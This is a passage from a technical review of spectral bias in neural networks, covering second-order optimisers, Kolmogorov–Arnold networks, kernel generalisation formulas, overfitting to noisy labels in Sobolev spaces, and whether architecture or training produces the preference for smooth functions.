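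For image classifiers there is no simple way to add a chosen high frequency, so Ramasinghe and colleagues first trained each network on randomly shuffled labels and then on the correct ones. All nine architectures reached 100% training accuracy on CIFAR-10 with either start, without data augmentation, but test accuracy was always lower after the shuffled labels. These four cover the range:

| Network | Test accuracy, random start | Test accuracy, shuffled labels first |
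| --- | --- | --- |
| DenseNet | 86.7% | 80.9% |
| VGG16 | 88.2% | 71.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 87.2% | 62.7% |
| ConvMixer | 86.7% | 49.3% |

The experiment shows that the starting weights can matter greatly even when the architecture and the final training data are the same. It is weaker evidence about frequency, because training on shuffled labels also changes the size of the weights and the hidden-layer features, and either change could reduce accuracy.

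### Newton and Gauss–Newton steps

Gradient descent reduces an error pattern with eigenvalue λ at a rate proportional to λ, because the pattern moves the weights by an amount proportional to √λ and this movement changes the output by another factor of √λ. A Gauss–Newton step divides the weight movement by λ, which evens out the rates. With Levenberg–Marquardt damping, the rate is λ/(γ + λ), where γ is the damping constant.

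Best McKay, Wetton and colleagues (2026), in *Error whitening*, argue that this effect is special to Gauss–Newton. Newton's method uses the full matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which for the squared loss is

(1/N) Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ + (1/N) Σᵢ rᵢ ∇²f(xᵢ).

The Gauss–Newton matrix is the first sum alone. Newton's method adds a term from the network's curvature, which can steer the step away from the error. This term disappears when the residuals are zero or the network is linear in its weights.

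A very wide network is nearly linear in its weights. *Convergence Analysis of Newton's Method for Neural Networks in the Overparameterized Limit* (Riedl, Spiliopoulos and Sirignano, 2026) proves that damped Newton steps then also give rates of λ/(γ + λ). With no damping (γ = 0), one full step would fit all the data in an infinitely wide network. For a finite network with n units, whose output is divided by n^β with β between ½ and 1, the bound on the distance from the infinite limit contains a term n^−(β−½). The paper's experiments use β = 0.52, so halving this term takes 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, times as many units. The theorem explains why Newton's method should weaken the bias, but it guarantees little at practical widths.

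The experiment is therefore important evidence in its own right. In May 2026, Riedl and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 tanh units on 128 samples of

y = 4x + sin 2πx + 0.8(sin 8πx + sin 10πx + sin 16πx).

The experiment compared gradient descent, Adam, Gauss–Newton and Newton's method over 100 random starts, with tuned learning rates for gradient descent and Adam. Newton's method reduced the loss considerably faster than gradient descent and Adam, both per step and per second of computing time. It also learned the separate waves at more similar speeds than gradient descent did. The highest-frequency wave has only 8 cycles per unit, so this is a mild test.

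Each Newton step requires much greater computing resources than a gradient step. This network has 3,000 weights, so the full matrix would have 9 million entries, and a network with a billion weights would need 10¹⁸. Riedl and colleagues avoid storing the matrix by solving for each step iteratively. Best McKay and colleagues use a compressed approximation of it, which they say does not scale to the largest networks.

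Gauss–Newton and Newton's method can behave very differently outside the wide limit. Best McKay and colleagues fitted the sum of a low-frequency and a higher-frequency wave in two inputs, using the fourth power of the error as the loss. Gauss–Newton reached a loss and a squared error orders of magnitude lower than Newton's method, Adam or Muon. When Newton's method had reached a loss of 0.01, the cosine of the angle between its step and the Gauss–Newton step was only 0.24, where 1 would mean the same direction. Newton's method also failed to train on a standard differential equation that Gauss–Newton solved. Jiang and colleagues found that Gauss–Newton's progress became less even across frequencies once the network left the kernel regime.

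Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon in Associative Memory Learning*, report that gradient descent learns "low-frequency components" slowly and that Muon, an optimiser that evens out the singular values of each gradient matrix, corrects this. Frequency here means how often a fact occurs in the training data, so this is a different effect from spectral bias. Under gradient descent, the loss on a fact with probability p falls like 1/(pt) over training time t, so rare facts are learned last, while under Muon the losses on all facts fall at nearly the same exponential rate.

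### Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

A Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN) puts a trainable function of one variable on every connection and adds up the results at each unit. Each function is usually a sum of B-splines, smooth bumps that are nonzero only over a short interval and, like hat functions, overlap little. For a single-layer KAN with d independent inputs, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest one that matters is at most a constant times d, however fine the grid of bumps. For a two-layer ReLU network with n units, the corresponding ratio can grow like n⁴.

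The guarantee covers a narrow class of functions. A single-layer KAN adds together functions that each take one input, so it cannot represent even the product of two inputs. The original spline version is also slow to compute, but a faster variant replaces the splines with Gaussian functions.

In April 2026, *Autocorrelation Reintroduces Spectral Bias in KANs for Time Series Forecasting* showed that the assumption of independent inputs also matters. A forecasting network receives the last p values of a series, and neighbouring values are usually similar. For two inputs of variance 1 with correlation ρ, the average direction has variance 1 + ρ and the difference direction has variance 1 − ρ. At ρ = 0.9 these are 1.9 and 0.1, so gradient descent has 19 times less signal for learning about the difference.

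Longer windows make the imbalance worse. If the correlation between values j steps apart is ρʲ, the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix approaches ((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ))² as the window grows. This limit is 9 for ρ = 0.5, 361 for ρ = 0.9 and about 40,000 for ρ = 0.99. In a leading-order approximation for a single-layer KAN, these extreme eigenvalues control how unequal the learning rates are. In experiments on synthetic series, KANs did become worse at learning high-frequency components as autocorrelation increased.

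This bias depends more on the principal modes of the inputs than on the function's frequency. The average and the difference of two values are both linear functions, but for successive values of a smooth series, the average varies much more than the difference.

The proposed remedy applies a discrete cosine transform to the window of past values before passing it to the KAN. The transform replaces the values with the amplitudes of slow and fast waves across the window, which are much less correlated than the values themselves. In the experiments, this substantially reduced the preference for low frequencies. But the transform is only a rotation, so it leaves the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix unchanged. In the linear example, the rates become equal only if the amplitudes are also rescaled to the same variance, which would amplify any noise in the weak, fast components.

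## Does a preference for smooth functions explain generalisation?

A preference for smooth functions can explain good predictions on new data when the target is also smooth and the labels contain little noise. The preference makes predictions worse on parity functions, where changing any single input bit flips the label. If the labels are noisy and the input has few dimensions, a network that fits the labels exactly with a near-minimal Sobolev norm will have some error that more data cannot remove. Part of the preference comes from the architecture, because many networks compute smooth functions even before training.

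The argument that smoothness explains generalisation, meaning accurate prediction on new data, has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Among the functions that fit the training data, training selects a smooth one.
2. The functions that people want networks to learn are smooth.
3. The selected function is therefore close to the target on new data.

Premise 1 is a theorem in the kernel regime, under the conditions set out earlier. The conclusion doesn't follow from the two premises alone, because two smooth functions can agree on the training data and differ elsewhere. How much they can differ depends on the number of examples and the noise in the labels.

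### Alignment between kernel and target

In *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020) derived a formula for the error of kernel regression on new data, which therefore also applies to very wide networks in the kernel regime. They used the replica method, a technique from statistical physics for averaging over random training sets.

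Suppose the minimum-norm fit passes through N random examples, and the target has coefficient cᵢ on the eigenfunction with eigenvalue λᵢ. Averaged over training sets, the fit recovers a fraction

mᵢ = Nλᵢ / (κ + Nλᵢ)

of that coefficient, where κ takes the value that makes all the fractions add up to N. The expected squared error on new data is approximately

E = [Σᵢ (1 − mᵢ)² cᵢ² + σ²γ] / (1 − γ), with γ = (1/N) Σᵢ mᵢ²,

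where σ² is the variance of the label noise. The fraction mᵢ has the same form as the filter for a squared-norm penalty, with κ/N as the strength of the penalty. A small training set therefore limits the average fit much as a penalty would, although the fit passes through every example. Canatar and colleagues call the resulting order "spectral bias" too, but here the eigenfunctions are learned in order as the number of examples grows, not as training time passes.

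A kernel whose M nonzero eigenvalues are all equal has no preference among its eigenfunctions. With N cleanly labelled examples, the formula gives an error of 1 − N/M relative to the target's squared size. If M is a million, 1,000 examples remove only 0.1% of the error. A kernel with unequal eigenvalues does much better if the target lies mostly in the eigenfunctions with the largest eigenvalues.

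To measure this alignment, the team computed the share of the target's squared norm that lies in the first r eigenfunctions. For the same kernel and inputs, and with clean labels, a target with a higher share than another at every r has a lower relative error at every training-set size. The team used the NTK of a two-layer network to compare two MNIST tasks, telling 0s from 1s and telling 8s from 9s. The eigenvalues were nearly the same for both tasks, but the share rose faster with r for 0s and 1s. The error on that task also fell faster with more examples, and the formula closely matched the measured errors for both.

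For one input and eigenvalues proportional to 1/k², the minimum-norm fit joins the data points with straight lines, and its error can be calculated directly. When it fits a wave sampled at 100 random points on a circle, its squared error is about 0.8% of the wave's mean square at frequency 5, 8% at frequency 10 and 147% at frequency 100. At frequency 100, always predicting zero would be better, with an error of 100%, because aliasing makes the fit follow slower waves.

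### Parity functions

The parity function is the product of all its inputs, each of which is +1 or −1. Xu and colleagues trained a tanh network on the parity of ten inputs, using 200 of the 1,024 possible inputs. The network's output over all 1,024 inputs differed from the parity function at almost every frequency. The parity function has its power at high frequencies, but the 200 samples also contain spurious low-frequency components, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the network learned these first. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, by contrast, the low-frequency components of the training labels closely matched those of the whole data set.

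Failure on parity does not by itself show that the preference did harm, because a learner with no preference would also have to guess on the other 824 inputs. A smaller gap in the data settles the question. Suppose the training set contains every input except one, whose correct label is y. Take the squared norm that weights each product of inputs by 1 plus its degree, the counterpart of a Sobolev norm of order 1. All ten inputs that differ from the missing one in a single sign have the label −y. If the fit has value v at the missing input, the part of the squared norm that depends on v is proportional to

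v² + 5(v + y)²,

which is smallest at v = −5y/6. The smoothest fit has seen 1,023 of the 1,024 labels and still predicts the wrong sign. If all products had equal weight, the prediction would be 0.

### Are natural targets smooth?

The spectra from MNIST and CIFAR-10 support the second premise for image classification, at least along the directions that Xu and colleagues examined. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested the premise by changing the network's preference and checking whether predictions improved. They represented the activation function as a curve through about 50 adjustable points. An inner loop trained a fresh network with each candidate curve, and an outer loop adjusted the points to minimise the error on held-out data. They measured the trained network's complexity by the total rise and fall of its output along straight paths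 between training examples.

On four image classification data sets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10, the learned activation functions improved accuracy only slightly. When the search started from ReLU, it ended at a curve close to GELU, which is already widely used. The preference of ordinary networks therefore suits these tasks well, perhaps because researchers developed these networks largely on image classification.

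The result changed when the team trained networks on the same images to output the class number itself, such as the value of a digit, instead of a score for each class. This target is a rougher function of the image because, for example, handwritten 4s and 9s can look alike but their values differ by 5. Learned activation functions now clearly improved accuracy, and the more accurate networks computed more complex functions.

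On 16 tabular data sets, ordinary ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, and learned activation functions closed the gap. The best level of complexity varied between data sets, and for some it was low. So the second premise holds for some natural tasks and fails for others. However, changing the activation function affected more than complexity. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, networks of equal complexity but different activation functions had different accuracies.

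### Exact fits to noisy labels

Even with a smooth target, the conclusion can fail if the labels are noisy. Suppose the target is constant, each label has independent noise of variance σ², and the fit joins neighbouring points with straight lines, which minimises ∫(f′)². At a fraction u of the way from one point to the next, the expected squared error is σ²[(1 − u)² + u²], and its average over u is 2σ²/3. The number of points does not appear in this result, so more data does not help. (The formula of Canatar and colleagues gives σ² here for large N. It correctly predicts that the error does not shrink, but its constant is 1.5 times too large.)

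Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*, proved in February 2026 that this happens much more generally. Their norms use the p-th powers of all derivatives up to order k, and p = 2 gives the Sobolev norms used so far. The theorem has these assumptions:

- The number of inputs d stays fixed as the number of examples N grows. The inputs come from a bounded region with a smooth boundary, and their density lies between two positive constants.
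- At every input, there is at least a fixed probability that the label, used as a prediction, would do worse than the best prediction by at least a fixed amount. Extreme labels are rare.
- The distribution of labels changes continuously with the input, and the best possible predictor has a finite norm of the same kind.
- The loss is continuous, is zero only for an exact match, and does not grow too fast. The squared loss qualifies.
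- The order k lies between d/p and 1.5d/p.

Now take any function that fits every label and whose norm is at most A times the smallest possible. With high probability, once N is large enough, its expected loss exceeds the best possible loss by at least

C · A^(−pd/(kp − d)),

where C > 0 does not depend on N. The proof compares how much norm an exact fit needs with how much it would need to escape the noise.

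1. A narrow bump at each training point, as tall as the label, gives an exact fit. The typical distance between neighbouring points is of order N^(−1/d), and a bump of that radius adds about N^(kp/d − 1) to the p-th power of the norm. All N bumps together add about N^(kp/d), so the smallest possible fit costs no more than that. Some points lie much closer together and need steeper bumps, and the upper limit on k keeps their total cost under control.
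2. A fixed share of the training points have a bad label and no very close neighbour. The regions around these points do not overlap, so they have to share the total norm. Most of them can have only about N^(kp/d − 1) each.
3. A Sobolev inequality limits how much a function can change over a short distance, given its norm nearby. With this much norm, the function must stay close to the bad label throughout a ball whose radius is a small multiple of N^(−1/d). Each ball has a volume of order 1/N, and there are of order N of them, so their total volume does not shrink.

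The factor A matters because a trained network in the kernel regime minimises a norm that is only equivalent to a Sobolev norm. With three inputs, the ReLU order is 2, which is within the theorem's range for p = 2, so the theorem covers the infinitely wide network. The bound can be weak, however, because it falls like A^(−2d) at the ReLU order (d + 1)/2. Doubling A divides the bound by 64 with three inputs and by about 6 × 10⁶⁰ with 101 inputs, so the theorem gives little information when there are many inputs.

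Stopping just before an exact fit does not avoid the problem. Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the spikes*, had already proved a similar result for p = 2 that requires only that the training error be below the noise level by a fixed fraction. A second theorem in the paper covers exact and nearly exact fits with kernels on a sphere for every Sobolev order above d/2, so it includes infinitely wide ReLU networks with any fixed number of inputs. This theorem bounds the average error over training sets, not the error for nearly every training set. Early stopping can still help if it leaves most of the noise unfitted.

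The derivatives of such fits are even less accurate than their values. Yang (2025), in *Sobolev norm inconsistency of kernel interpolation*, measured the error of minimum-norm fits in norms between the L² norm and the RKHS norm. When the RKHS norm is equivalent to a Sobolev norm, the result implies that the squared error in the Sobolev norm of a lower positive order r grows at least about as fast as N^(2r/d). In the straight-line fit, this happens because the noise in the labels stays the same size as the points move closer together, so the slopes between them become steeper and even the smoothest exact fit becomes rougher as the data set grows.

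These theorems do not cover every case in which networks fit noise. Karhadkar and colleagues cite work by Kornowski and colleagues in which two-layer networks fit noisy labels without harm if the input dimension is at least of order N² log N, where N is the number of training examples. MNIST, with 784 input dimensions and 60,000 training images, is very far from meeting this condition, and Karhadkar and colleagues describe the range in between as open. Harmless overfitting is also more common in classification, where an error in the output matters only if it changes the predicted class.

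### Smooth functions with spikes

An exact fit can be harmless even with few inputs if it follows the target almost everywhere and reaches the noisy labels through very narrow spikes. Researchers call this benign overfitting. To produce such fits, Haas and colleagues add two kernels,

K(x, x′) = K_smooth(x, x′) + ρ K_spike(x, x′),

where ρ is small and K_spike equals 1 when x = x′ and is almost zero beyond a tiny distance. On the training points, the spike part is then close to ρ times the identity matrix. The coefficients αᵢ of the exact fit therefore solve almost the same equations as a fit with K_smooth alone and a penalty of strength ρ on the squared norm. Away from the training points, the spike part vanishes and leaves that penalised fit, which smooths out the noise. At a training point, the spike adds ραᵢ, which is exactly what the penalised fit lacks.

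The error on new data provably goes to zero as N grows, if ρ shrinks slowly enough and the width of the spikes shrinks somewhat faster than N^(−2/d). With suitable choices of ρ and the width, the error falls at the best possible rate for many Sobolev targets, up to logarithmic factors.

The spikes make the Sobolev norm very large. A spike of width w and fixed height adds about w^(d − 2s) to the squared norm of order s. With N spikes of width N^(−2/d), the squared norm is about N^(2s/d − 1) times the smallest possible for an exact fit. This factor grows without limit as N increases, because s is greater than d/2. The table shows the effect for 100 evenly spaced points on a circle of length 1, with a constant target and noise of variance σ².

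| Exact fit | Squared error on new data | ∫(f′)² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Straight lines between the points | 0.67σ² | 20,000σ² |
| Target plus spikes of half-width 0.001 | 0.067σ² | 200,000σ² |
| Target plus spikes of half-width 0.0001 | 0.0067σ² | 2,000,000σ² |

Each tenfold reduction in error makes the squared seminorm ten times larger. The spiky fit does minimise one norm, the RKHS norm of the combined kernel. For any fixed N, that norm can be equivalent to an ordinary Sobolev norm, but the constants in the equivalence grow with N.

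The formula of Canatar and colleagues shows why the method works. Noise adds σ²γ/(1 − γ) to the error, and γ is small when the fit spreads the noise over many eigenfunctions and recovers only a small fraction of each. With M equal eigenvalues, the added error is σ²N/(M − N), or about 0.01σ² for 100 examples and 10,000 eigenfunctions. The narrow spike contributes small, nearly equal eigenvalues over a very wide range of frequencies, while the smooth kernel provides the large eigenvalues needed to learn the target.

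Haas and colleagues also built the spikes into a network by changing its activation function from ReLU(x) to approximately

ReLU(x) + 0.014 sin(100x + π/4).

They trained two-layer networks with 20,000 hidden units on 15 noisy points on a circle. The ordinary ReLU network fitted the noise and predicted poorly. The network with the added wave also fitted every point, but its test error was close to the best possible. Removing the wave from the activation function after training left a smooth curve near the target. The data set was tiny, and other amplitudes and frequencies of the wave worked less well.

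This counters the claim that exact fits to noisy data must be harmful when there are few inputs. It does not support the argument that a small Sobolev norm explains good predictions, because the network's good predictions depend on spikes that make its norm large.

### Training or architecture?

Random weights can produce the preference for smooth functions without training, although the first premise is that training produces it. *Neural Redshift* (Teney, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) drew random weights for many small networks and computed the average frequency of their outputs over a two-dimensional grid of inputs. Nearly all the ReLU networks computed low-frequency functions, whatever their depth and the size of their weights. With tanh, Gaussian or sine activations, the frequency rose sharply with depth and weight size. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output,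 lowered the frequency, while multiplying hidden values together raised it and width had no effect.

These differences carried over to trained networks. In one task, the label depended on the remainder when the sum of several whole numbers is divided by 10, 7 or 4. Smaller divisors make the label alternate faster as the sum increases. ReLU networks could fit the training data perfectly for all three divisors but predicted new cases well only for 10. Some networks with other activations predicted new cases well for all three, after the team tuned a factor that scales the activation's input. Since all the networks were trained with gradient descent, the difference came from the architecture.

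A low-frequency preference can also select the wrong function when two functions fit the training data. In another test, each image showed a digit beside a band of colour, and the digit and the colour each predicted the label. Networks that favoured low complexity relied on the colour. The digit had the most influence in networks that favoured intermediate complexity.

In earlier work, Chiang and colleagues found that networks predict well even without gradient descent, if their weights are guessed at random until a guess fits the training data. Teney and colleagues reproduced this result with the squared loss, but not with an architecture whose random weights produce all frequencies equally. The random guesses therefore predict well because of how the architecture turns weights into functions. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) describes related work by Valle-Pérez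 and colleagues, in which the probability of sampling a function at random correlated with how often SGD found it.

Training still affects how smooth the learned function is. Ramasinghe and colleagues showed that the starting weights can leave high frequencies in a trained ReLU network. Teney and colleagues dispute that the starting function is the cause, because a complex starting function did not lead to a complex solution in their test. Both findings can hold if training removes the high-frequency components that disturb the fit at the training points and leaves the rest.

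We can separate the contributions of architecture and training more exactly in the limit of infinite width. Suppose we draw random weights from a normal distribution and keep only the networks that fit the data. The average of these networks is the minimum-norm fit for a kernel that depends on the architecture, as Haas and colleagues explain. Gradient descent reaches the same function if it trains only the output layer and the initial function is zero. For ReLU networks on a circle, the corresponding Sobolev order is 2. Training every layer with NTK scaling lowers the order to 1. In this case, the preference for smoothness comes from the architecture, and training the hidden layers weakens it.

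A theorem from October 2026 shows that random fits can generalise without any preference from training. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider a ReLU network of width W and depth D and choose its weights uniformly at random from all bounded weights that fit N examples. If a smaller network of width w and depth d matches the target closely enough, the probability of a wrong prediction is at most of order

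wdWD/N,

leaving out logarithms. A prediction counts as wrong if it misses the target by more than a chosen tolerance. For W = 1,000, D = 10, w = 10 and d = 5, the numerator is 500,000, although the network has about 10 million weights.

The proof counts weight settings. The large network can copy the small one using w units in each layer, while strongly negative biases switch off the rest. The outgoing weights of the inactive units can then take any value without effect. Only about wW of the W² weights in each layer need to be controlled, so a large volume of weight settings gives good predictions. A network that is wrong with probability t fits N clean examples with probability at most (1 − t)^N. With enough examples, the good settings greatly outnumber the bad ones that still fit.

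Madhow and Wang also show that if a fraction ε of the labels are wrong, the bound levels off at order Wε. Since it bounds a probability, it is uninformative once Wε exceeds 1, which for W = 1,000 means more than one wrong label in a thousand. They acknowledge that nobody could run this learning rule in practice.

The theorem favours functions that small networks can compute, and these need not be smooth. For example, a narrow network with about L layers can exactly compute Matus Telgarsky's sawtooth, which Ganguli and Constantinescu tested. The number of examples that random fits need to learn it grows only like a power of L, whereas joining the data with straight lines requires examples on each of the 2^(L−1) teeth. Gradient descent failed to learn the sawtooth, so its preferences must differ from those of random fits.
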